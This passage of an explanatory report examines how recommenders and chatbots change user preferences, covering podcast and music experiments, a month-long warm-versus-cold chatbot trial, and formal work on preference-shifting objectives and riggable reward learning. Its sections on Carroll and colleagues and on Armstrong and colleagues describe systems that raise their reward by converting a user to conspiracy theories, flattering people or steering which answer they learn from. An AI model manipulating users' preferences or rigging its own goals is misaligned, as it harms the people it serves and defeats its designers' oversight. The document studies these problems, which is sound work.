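Personalised recommendations seemed to narrow the range of podcasts each person played. Holtz and colleagues measured this range with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who plays podcasts from one category and about 0.69 for someone who divides their plays equally between two. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Listeners in that group also differed about 6% more from one another in the categories they chose.

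The drop in entropy is weaker evidence of narrower listening than it looks, because some podcasts belong to several categories and Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. Someone who played a single podcast therefore counted as having broader listening if it had two category tags than if it had one. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop came from podcasts with fewer tags.

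The experiment changed only the home screen, but people with personalised recommendations also played 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect preferences. Alternatively, people may have found a show on the home screen and later searched for the next episode.

The study followed the same people for another 11 weeks. The differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, even for podcasts that people had found for themselves. The comparison isn't perfect, because in late May Spotify gave everyone the personalised version, which would have made the groups more alike anyway. But the differences had begun to shrink soon after the experiment ended. This suggests that the recommendations mostly changed which podcasts were easy to find and did little to change people's tastes.

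Studies disagree about whether recommendations make people's choices more alike. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research by Hosanagar and co-authors in which personalised recommendations led people to buy more songs and a more similar mix of them, whereas Spotify listeners' choices became less alike. Holtz and colleagues attribute such conflicts to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) calls the evidence on loops that reinforce people's preferences mixed and inconclusive.

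### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, gave participants a final questionnaire a month after the recommendations had stopped. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not very familiar with electronic music, and analysed data from the 94 who took part regularly. After four weeks of ordinary listening, the participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard 20 kinds of electronic music and the other only trance.

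Participants' openness to electronic music rose slightly over the four weeks of mixes, but a month later the rise was no longer statistically significant. The median score was 4 out of 5 throughout. The variety of the mixes made no detectable difference to openness. The mixes totalled only about an hour, and participants played roughly an hour of their own music every day, so a large change would have been surprising. Because every participant heard some electronic music, openness may also have risen for some other reason, such as answering the same questions every week.

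What people learned about the music lasted better. Before listening, 79% of the group given varied mixes disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. Afterwards only about half disagreed, and the figure was about the same a month later. Their idea of the music had changed, but there was no clear sign that they wanted to hear more of it.

The participants believed they had become more open. At the end, they recalled their earlier attitude as about neutral, although around three-quarters of them had been in the more open half of the scale at the time. People may therefore remember their tastes as having changed more than they did.

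Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, found that over six weeks the top tracks in participants' Spotify profiles moved somewhat closer to a genre they had chosen to explore with the researchers' tool. Because participants picked the genre themselves, they may have been following up an interest they already had.

### How far results about opinion apply to taste

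Some of the largest experiments on recommendations concern political opinion, and they have shown little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a website that imitated YouTube. The researchers made some people's video recommendations more politically slanted than others'. People watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The researchers detected no polarising effect in the short term.

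This is good evidence that recommenders don't quickly change every opinion people hold, but it applies only partly to taste. People often have reasons for their political opinions, and they hear about politics from many other sources. A first impression of an unfamiliar song has much less to keep it from changing, and in laboratory studies, mere exposure has changed ratings of unfamiliar things within a single session. Someone could also develop a taste for partisan videos without changing their political views.

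Longer exposure may have a larger effect, even on opinion. In a seven-week experiment on a social media platform, researchers switched some active American users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and their views on several issues became more conservative. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which stayed in their feeds afterwards. A music recommender could have a similar lasting effect, because a listener who turns it off still has the playlists and saved albums it helped them collect.

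### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated exposure. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, displays of emotion and attempts to build a relationship. The researchers made them by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity or subtracting it, which gave finer control than written instructions would have. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics. In a second study, another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

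After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or only about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cold versions. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

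Attachment developed differently. Users of the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when their conversations ended. Sadness grew over the month in every group, and a little faster with the warmer versions. At the end, users of the warm versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by about 6 points. In the second study, one conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

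Users didn't seem to benefit much. They felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions of the chatbot. After a month, there was no detectable difference in emotional or social health between people who used a warm version and people who used a cold one.

The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

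Kirk and colleagues also classified people by how their own answers changed. Over the month, 23% grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. That figure is weak evidence alone, because roughly a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were random noise. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference was one more for every 11 people when the comparison was between discussing personal matters with a warm version and discussing politics with a cold one.

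Sadness at parting is also a debatable measure of how much people want something. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The household in the earlier model of habit would have strongly resisted losing air conditioning that had added little to its lasting satisfaction.

To avoid relying only on what people said, Kirk and colleagues let them spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

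The trial shows that a month of use can change what people say they want next. It doesn't establish a lasting preference, because people stated their intentions just as they were losing access, and some may not have acted on them.

### When people seek out what they like less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a record of use mainly reflects wanting. A system that infers value from use will therefore misjudge value when someone wants a thing much more or less than they like it.

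Suppose someone decides each evening whether to open a chatbot or do something else, and the choice depends on the chatbot's pull according to the earlier formula with β = 1. At first, the pull and the enjoyment the chatbot brings are both 1, compared with 0 for the alternative, so the person opens it on 73% of evenings. Some months later, the pull has risen to 2 and the enjoyment has fallen to 0.5, so the person opens it on 88% of evenings. A learner that treats choices as a measure of value will estimate that the chatbot's value to this person has doubled, even though their enjoyment of it has halved.

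Relying on first impressions would not solve the problem. Developers typically train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions' advantage looked nearly three times as large in the first conversation as in the twentieth. Asking people again after weeks of use would correct some of that error, provided the service didn't show them a predicted rating first.

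Usage logs could also lead to the opposite mistake of missing an improvement. About 14% of the participants came to like their chatbot more without becoming more attached to it, and they may not have used it more often.

People also have good reasons to seek out things they don't much like. In the electronic music study, the group given varied mixes seemed to like them slightly less than the trance group liked theirs, though the difference could be due to chance. But in a typical session, 15 people in the varied group chose to explore the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group. Some did so after sessions they had disliked. Porcaro and colleagues attribute this to curiosity. From a log of plays, you could not tell a curious listener from someone who keeps returning to music they no longer enjoy.

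### Effects over years

These experiments exposed people to a system for seven weeks at most, while people can use the same music service for a decade. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) notes that companies' own tests also often last only a few weeks, which makes long-term effects hard to predict.

Extrapolating from short experiments is risky because the long-term effect depends on how quickly shifts in taste fade. If a recommender shifted someone's taste by 0.02 standard deviations a month, most experiments would be far too small to detect it. The accumulated shift would never exceed 0.04 if half of it faded every month, but would reach 0.7 after five years if only 2% did. The podcast experiment suggests rapid fading, but tastes that people have acted on for years may fade more slowly than those picked up in two weeks. Americans who moved house, for example, kept some of their old brand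 preferences for a very long time.

To measure fading, researchers have to stop the recommendations and check again later. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* reports an experiment that did this for individual songs. Over six weeks, a Spotify playlist suggested unfamiliar songs to people, each up to three times. A month after the suggestions ended, the researchers asked whether people had gone back to the songs. This tests lasting taste more directly than a rating on the day, though it relies on people's memories.

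There is even less evidence about AI-made music and images. Smith's experiments with AI-generated art did not adapt the pictures to each viewer. A service that generates music could change the music itself after every skip, and a study that shows everyone the same fixed set of works can't measure how that would affect a listener's taste.

A company can measure slow effects only if it keeps a comparison group, and it usually loses that group when it gives a successful feature to everyone, as Spotify did within a month of the podcast experiment. However, Spotify also left a "long-term hold out" group of users out of experiments on the home screen. Comparing such a group with other users after several years could show whether their tastes had diverged, but both groups would have had recommendations from other parts of the app, and the comparison would miss anyone who tired of the service and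 left.

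## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve

A thermostat or a recommender can change people's tastes as a side effect of, for example, saving energy. But a system that plans ahead may also gain by changing them. If its designers reward it for keeping people satisfied, it can earn that reward by getting people to want what is easy to provide, as well as by giving them what they already want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in a 2019 book. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, asked which version of a person a system should serve if it can affect which version exists.

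### A weak boiler

Suppose a house has a weak boiler and winter lasts 180 days. The owner likes 22 °C, but the boiler can reach that on only half of the days, and on the others the house stays at 20 °C. A day at the temperature the owner likes scores 10 points, and any other day scores 0. After 60 days in a row at 20 °C, the owner starts to like 20 °C and from then on finds 22 °C too warm.

A thermostat that aims for 22 °C all winter scores 90 × 10 = 900 points. One that holds the house at 20 °C scores nothing for the first 60 days and 10 points on each of the other 120, for a total of 1,200. The thermostat therefore scores more by changing the owner's taste than by serving the original one. A system that learned by trial and error would find the higher-scoring strategy, given enough simulated winters.

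### A model in which rewards can change

Engineers usually describe planning problems like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

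There is only one reward function, so the person's preferences can't change. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process allows them to. It has five parts:

- States: the situation outside the person, such as the weather and the temperature of the room.
- Cognitive states: anything about the person that affects how they judge what happens, such as the temperature they are used to.
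- Actions: what the system can do, such as heating the house to 20 or 22 °C.
- A transition function: the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state together, so that today's heating can affect what the owner likes tomorrow.
- A family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state.

Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps the person would go through in a different cognitive state. The owner who likes 22 °C can therefore give a winter at 20 °C a low score, even though they would be content by the end of it. If one policy is best according to every reward function, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which scores count.

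The model doesn't specify what counts as a change in the person. Someone who refuses breakfast because they have just eaten still likes breakfast. Carroll and colleagues think satiation generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they point out that current reward-learning methods don't reliably distinguish it from lasting changes.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each step at 10 if he is left alone and −100 if he is shown conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original scoring.

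Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time.

| Horizon (steps) | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of more than two steps, the system always shows Bob conspiracy theories. Before his preferences changed, Bob would have scored ten steps of them at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but it energises her, and then she wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob, and think the system should listen to the original Bob, would be less troubled by what happens to Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule that uses only the states, actions and scores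 can treat them differently. Two music players could also have the same numbers, even if one leads someone to string quartets and the other to whatever tracks are cheapest to license.

Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from the original. Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether scores from different selves are comparable.

They also prove a more general result. Suppose a person starts in one cognitive state, a certain action moves them to a second, and nothing can move them back. If the best average score the system can get in the long run is higher after the change than without it, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the scores given at the time will change the person. The system bears the cost of changing them once and collects the gain at every later step, so even a small gain eventually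 outweighs the cost. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same reasoning applies.)

However, "long enough" can be very long. With the weak boiler, changing the owner's preference is worthwhile if the winter lasts more than 120 days. If the boiler could reach 22 °C on 99 days out of 100, the change would take 6,000 days to become worthwhile, which is more than 30 winters.

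### Why a shorter horizon is not enough

Systems that don't look far ahead may seem safer, and they do rule out some kinds of influence. A thermostat that plans 30 days ahead can't account for the owner adapting after 60. One that plans 100 days ahead could, but it would score only 400 by changing the owner's preference, compared with 500 by aiming for 22 °C.

But a short horizon can also encourage influence by leaving out its later harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but makes people trust the recommendations less over time. A system that optimises only one step ahead would choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

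A system can also change people without gaining from it. The greedy recommender in Curmei and co-authors' simulations optimised only for the next rating, but it still moved users towards the items it kept recommending. And if a company tests many such short-term recommenders and keeps the one with the most subscribers after a year, the company is still optimising for a long-term result.

### Eight objectives for one winter

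Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to the house with the weak boiler, assuming that without the automatic thermostat the owner would have aimed for 22 °C by hand.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Aiming for 22 °C | Holding 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The owner's on each day, for that day | 900 | 1,200 |
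| Final reward | The owner's at the end, for the whole winter | 900 | 1,800 |
| Initial reward | The owner's at the start, for the whole winter | 900 | 0 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the owner would have given each day without the system | 900 | 0 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | 900 | Not allowed |
| Myopic reward | The owner's today, for today only | 10 if the boiler can reach it | 0 at first |
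| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the owner, chosen in advance | 900 | 0 or 1,800 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's, and none may do worse than if the system did nothing | 900 from both versions | Not allowed |

Real-time and final reward both lead the thermostat to change the owner. Final reward creates the stronger incentive to do so because it ignores the first 60 days of discomfort. By spring the owner likes 20 °C and so approves of the whole winter. Under final reward, the system would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, since the converted Bob assigns a reward of 100 and the original Bob assigns 10. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly optimise real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to optimising final reward, which may help to explain why they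 flatter people.

A system that optimises initial reward protects the owner's taste for 22 °C, but it would also protect a taste the owner had good reason to lose. A music player that learned someone's tastes in January would keep serving those tastes for years, and might gain by stopping that person from discovering anything new. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to prefer whichever job they do more, delivering onions or finished soups. A robot helper that serves a player's initial liking for soups would stop the player from picking up an onion, in case they started to enjoy it. Under real-time reward, the robot would block the plates until the player came to like delivering onions. Each soup needs three onions, so a player who likes delivering them can score more points.

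A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to write, and he comes to hate being a poet. The assistant keeps him at it anyway, because it counts only his original preferences. Updating the preferences it counts from time to time may not help people whose tastes the system has already changed. If the system keeps someone a conspiracy theorist and asks again what they want, they will ask for more conspiracy theories.

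The natural shifts reward allows for change, but only for change that would have happened anyway. A system using it would not help someone come to love string quartets if they would never have found them alone. The designers also need to know what would have happened without the system, which Carroll and co-authors tried to estimate for recommenders in 2022. For a thermostat, it is hard to say what "without the system" means. Turning off the heating exposes the owner to cold, and any default temperature exposes the owner to that temperature.

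With privileged reward, the designers have to choose which version of the person the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A thermostat cannot observe such a person, and medical advice would probably not settle the choice between 20 and 22 °C.

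A system with a myopic reward serves whatever the person currently likes. If the boiler broke for two months and the owner got used to 20 °C, the thermostat would keep the house at that temperature after the repair. A myopic music player would also never play a difficult piece that takes several hearings to enjoy.

Constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability are the most cautious objectives. Suppose the thermostat can reach 22 °C every day by starting the boiler before dawn. Constrained real-time reward allows this because the owner goes on liking 22 °C, but unambiguous desirability forbids it. The second rule gives a veto to every version of the owner that the system could produce, even one that never exists, and an owner used to 20 °C would score the winter at 0, compared with 900 if the thermostat did nothing. The rule allows influence that every version welcomes, and among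 the permitted policies it picks one that can't be improved for one version without harming another. But in cases like Bob's and Diana's, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for all cases. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people often help friends whose tastes are changing without a theory of whose preferences count. The reward functions in their model don't directly score a move from one set of preferences to another, so the model can't directly represent Diana's wish to become someone who enjoys exercise, which a friend would consider. They suggest adding such meta-preferences.

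### Learning that a system can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues had earlier studied systems that learn what to aim for while already acting on it, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). In their example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer settles the question. The reward is 10 if the child ends up aiming to be a banker and 1 if the child ends up aiming to be a doctor.

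If the parents agree, asking either one reveals their opinion. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on facts that the learner can't change. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost the child 1 point whichever career was right, because becoming a banker would still leave 9 points, compared with 1 for becoming a doctor.

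Some learning falls in between: the child can't rig it but can still influence it. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career. A chess example shows why this influence matters. A coin toss decides which side a program plays and gives it the goal of winning. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Swapping doesn't change the chance that the goal will be a win for White or a win for Black, but it makes the goal much easier to achieve, since losing at chess is easy.

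Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where the agents could ask a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", an agent with a riggable learning process avoided asking and collected the money. It earned 4.9 according to its own estimate, which still gave each career even odds, but −0.1 according to the reward function the parents would have given it, when it could have earned 0.9. A thermostat could similarly avoid evidence that its owner would prefer 22 °C by never trying that temperature.

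If a thermostat's goal is to provide whatever its owner likes in March, the goal is riggable, because the thermostat's settings over the winter affect what the owner likes by then. Providing whatever the owner liked when the thermostat arrived would avoid this problem. Armstrong and colleagues offer a more general solution, in which the system aims for whatever the person would have wanted if it had followed some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling a machine to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

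This solution requires designers to settle a lot in advance, including the default policy and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the system is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing such modifications is a serious drawback in a home, where people reasonably expect to be able to change their minds. Protecting the learning process also doesn't protect the person, since in the reluctant poet example the assistant serves a goal that it can't alter and changes the man as a result.

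### Parfit on desires that have passed

Philosophers asked which of a person's changing desires should count long before there were systems to serve those desires. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who pays for fifty years into a fund to save Venice, then loses interest in the city because of a new passion, and he asks whether that person still has a reason to pay.

Some philosophers think that a rational person should try to fulfil all of their desires, whenever in life they have them. On that view, someone who has stopped wanting to save Venice should probably still pay to save it, since the desire was strong and lasted fifty years, and few years remain for their new passion. Parfit thinks this should embarrass these philosophers, because the person doesn't want to pay and never will again. The philosophers could reply that past desires don't count, but then it matters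 when someone has a desire, and it becomes harder to insist that future desires count as much as present ones.

Many past desires are easier to dismiss, because people hold them on the condition that they last. In Parfit's example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. Most preferences about comfort and taste are probably like this. An owner who liked 22 °C in October wanted the house at 22 °C in March only if that would still feel comfortable. A wish to keep the house warm for a frail parent doesn't carry this condition, and neither does a wish not to have one's tastes altered by a machine. There may therefore be good reason for the thermostat to follow the owner's new comfort temperature in March, but that doesn't justify the thermostat's having changed that temperature.

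Parfit also discusses desires that depend on values. If someone drops a desire because they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting, it seems rational to ignore the old desire, except in the minority of cases where we regard the change as a corruption. But the same reasoning applies to future values. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who values risk and spontaneity now but expects to value security and status in twenty years. This person might give the future values no weight, or might treat both sets as tastes and plan for both.

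Parfit defends the view that what people have most reason to do depends on their present desires, as long as those desires aren't irrational. This view suits a person making their own decisions better than it suits a system that can change what the person wants. A thermostat that checked its owner's present desires each day and acted on them would follow any change in those desires that it had caused. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the further claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts Parfit's argument for it.

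### Pettigrew's committee of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book published in 2020, Pettigrew (2018) argues that past desires sometimes count. His character Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and study, then lost interest in music and came to love physics. Her earlier selves' sacrifices helped win her a place at university, so Pettigrew thinks she owes their wishes some weight. If someone worked for years to understand opera and later lost interest, their earlier taste might deserve similar weight. The case seems weaker for a past preference for a warm room, because it is harder to see what the person sacrificed for it.

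More generally, Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and proposes valuing each outcome by a weighted average:

value = w₁ × past self's value + w₂ × present self's value + w₃ × future self's value

where the weights add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the person uses their current beliefs about how likely each possibility is.

In the earlier example of the winter with the weak boiler, the present owner gives 900 to aiming for 22 °C and 0 to holding 20 °C. The future owner who is used to 20 °C gives 900 to aiming for 22 °C and 1,800 to holding 20 °C. If we leave out past selves and give the future self weight w and the present self weight 1 − w, aiming for 22 °C is worth 900 whatever w is, and holding 20 °C is worth 1,800 × w. The thermostat should therefore hold 20 °C, and so change what the owner prefers, if w is more than one half.

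The answer therefore depends on how much weight each of a person's selves gets. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the only rational constraint Pettigrew's theory puts on these weights is that they add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest what would be reasonable, such as giving more weight to selves psychologically closer to the present one. Burri replies with the example of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later prefer charity. Favouring the closer self would have Fernando give to charity and Fernanda buy portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her future self because its values are morally better. There is usually no such moral difference between preferring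 20 °C and preferring 22 °C, so it is even less clear what the weights should be.

The selves' scores must also be on the same scale. If the future owner's points were worth twice as much, the thermostat should change the owner once w exceeded one third. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to comparing values between selves. Carroll and colleagues also warn that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

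Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the present self as holding power on behalf of the group of selves until the next one takes over. An automatic system complicates this because it holds some of that power and can influence which self comes next. Pettigrew's weights alone don't distinguish a future self who developed by growing up from one a system produced, whereas Elster's tests for adaptive preferences at least take into account how a preference arose.

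Pettigrew addressed manipulation more directly in later work on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The case of the owner at 20 °C would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test from single nudges to a system's whole policy, and has the same problem that one objecting self can block nearly everything.

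### From preferences to values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Zhi-Xuan and co-authors did in 2024, that a record of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. It proposes that systems use "thick models of value", which record what people care about, and why, in a structured form. A change in someone's values can then count as an improvement if, for example, it corrects an error or omission in the old ones. This offers a way to tell Diana's case from Bob's, which the scores alone did not.

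One existing method is to interview people about difficult choices and ask what they pay attention to when choosing. Someone who says they want to be healthy might turn out to care about vitality and joy in moving rather than living as long as possible. Participants also judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

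For the thermostat, this could reveal that the owner dislikes waste and worries about a parent's health. It would help less with the choice between 20 and 22 °C. Edelman and colleagues list tastes, along with fads and addictions, among the signals that a good model should separate from values. That is sensible if the aim is to keep a passing taste from being mistaken for a value, but it leaves open how a system should treat tastes, which are most of what a music player can learn from behaviour. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also leave open how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think through their values or subtly manipulating them.

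Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on how preferences change. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They would judge a system by how it changes all four over time. These changes should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound information and protected from manipulation, and they should leave people more able to act when the future is uncertain.

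Distinguishing layers of preference helps when a system satisfies one kind at another's expense. A music player might satisfy a listener's nightly want for something undemanding while their long-standing ambition to learn about opera fades. Looking at the whole path of a person's changing preferences also allows for good influence. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose.

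Kanwal and Tran regard asking people about their preferences as a way of influencing those preferences, so asking does not solve the problem either. They cite research suggesting that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain, as they often are for unfamiliar music. A music player that asks a new listener to choose between two unknown songs may therefore create some of the taste it records. The same concern applies to interviews about values.

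Their conditions require endorsement on reflection but don't settle which reflection should count when a person's view changes. In October, the owner of the weak boiler would reject a plan to get them used to 20 °C, but in March the same owner might think it over carefully and be glad of it.

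## Ways to separate a person's values from a system's influence

Designers first need to know how much a thermostat has changed its owner's preferences, whichever version of those preferences it should serve. They can rarely learn this from a log of one person living with one system, however long the log is. To learn more, researchers have to vary or remove the system's influence, compare people with different pasts, model how tastes change, or ask people directly.

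### Living at two temperatures

Take the simulated occupant whose comfort temperature moves partly towards the room and partly back towards a baseline. After a long spell at 20 °C this occupant prefers 20.5 °C, and after a long spell at 24 °C prefers 23.5 °C. The room was 4 °C warmer the second time but the preference rose by only 3 °C, which gives a slope of 0.75. The baseline then follows from

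preferred temperature = slope × room temperature + (1 − slope) × baseline

since 20.5 = 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × baseline only if the baseline is 22 °C.

A single spell gives one equation with two unknowns. All of these people would prefer 20.5 °C after a long time at 20 °C:

| Slope | Baseline (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed taste) | 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 25 |

If the occupant preferred exactly 20 °C after living at 20 °C, and 24 °C after living at 24 °C, the slope would be 1 and the baseline would drop out of the formula. This person comes to like whatever temperature they live in, so there is no original preference to find. If the slope is just below 1, a small error in measuring preferences can greatly change the estimated baseline. With a true slope of 0.95 and a baseline of 22 °C, overestimating the second preference by 0.1 °C would raise the estimated baseline to 24 °C.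 With a slope of 0.75, the same error would raise it by only about 0.2 °C.

The occupant also has to spend a long time at each temperature. If the occupant moved to a room at 24 °C after months at 20 °C, a thermostat that measured the preference two weeks later would record 22.4 °C and calculate a baseline of 21 °C. The thermostat would have to prompt the occupant or test brief changes, because the occupant might say nothing at many different temperatures. The occupant would also have to agree to the process, since few people would put up with a sudden rise of 4 °C for the sake of a measurement.

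Two spells also can't show whether the relationship is a straight line. If this occupant adapted to warmth three times as fast as to cold, as in the earlier variation, the preferences would be 21 and 23.5 °C. The calculated baseline would then be 22.7 °C, although the true one is 22 °C. A third spell at 22 °C could reveal the error, but only if the thermostat could measure preferences to within about a quarter of a degree.

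Even a well-measured baseline may result from slower adaptation. A preference for 22 °C could come from twenty years of living in warm houses, yet it would look permanent in an experiment lasting one winter.

### Hold-out groups

Companies usually compare different customers and seldom put one customer through several long spells. They choose some customers at random for a hold-out group that goes without a feature or keeps an older version of it. This measures an average effect, which can hide large differences between people. Suppose half of the occupants have a slope of 1 and no baseline, and the other half have a slope of 0.5 and a baseline of 22 °C. On average they prefer 20.5 °C after a spell at 20 °C and 23.5 °C after one at 24 °C, like the single occupant above. A researcher who saw only the averages would infer a baseline of 22 °C for everyone, though half of them have none.

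*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hold-out experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, the control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements shifted viewing from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. They also raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%, so the control group missed out on little.

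The loss was small partly because the two groups had similar experiences. Both had personalised recommendations, which account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix, so the comparison measures the effect of two months of engineering, not of recommendations as a whole. Aridor and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each person's tastes are fixed and a recommendation just makes a title easier to choose. The same results could arise if some people had acquired a taste for less popular programmes. To tell the difference, Netflix would have to give both groups the same recommender afterwards and see whether their viewing still differed.

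A control group with less personalisation is more informative but costs more. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewing that separates the effect of a recommendation from people's tastes and from the effects of what they watched before. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used an older method of personalisation and by 12% if it ranked titles by popularity. In an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, researchers stopped using personal data to choose recommendations for half of more than 500,000 customers, and purchases fell by 81%, according to Harvard Business Review (2024). Companies can limit the total cost by keeping the group small. In an experiment described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users*, the furniture retailer Wayfair showed popular items to only 5% of customers.

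These figures may overstate what the hold-out group loses. If a recommender creates some of the wants it satisfies, people without it could watch or buy less and miss nothing. Treating lower engagement as a loss to the user assumes that the recommender serves wants people already had, which is what the hold-out group is supposed to help test.

Hold-out groups can last long enough to detect slow changes. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis used an existing Facebook hold-out group as a nine-year experiment on advertising, partly because people can take a long time to adjust their behaviour.

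### Random items in an ordinary feed

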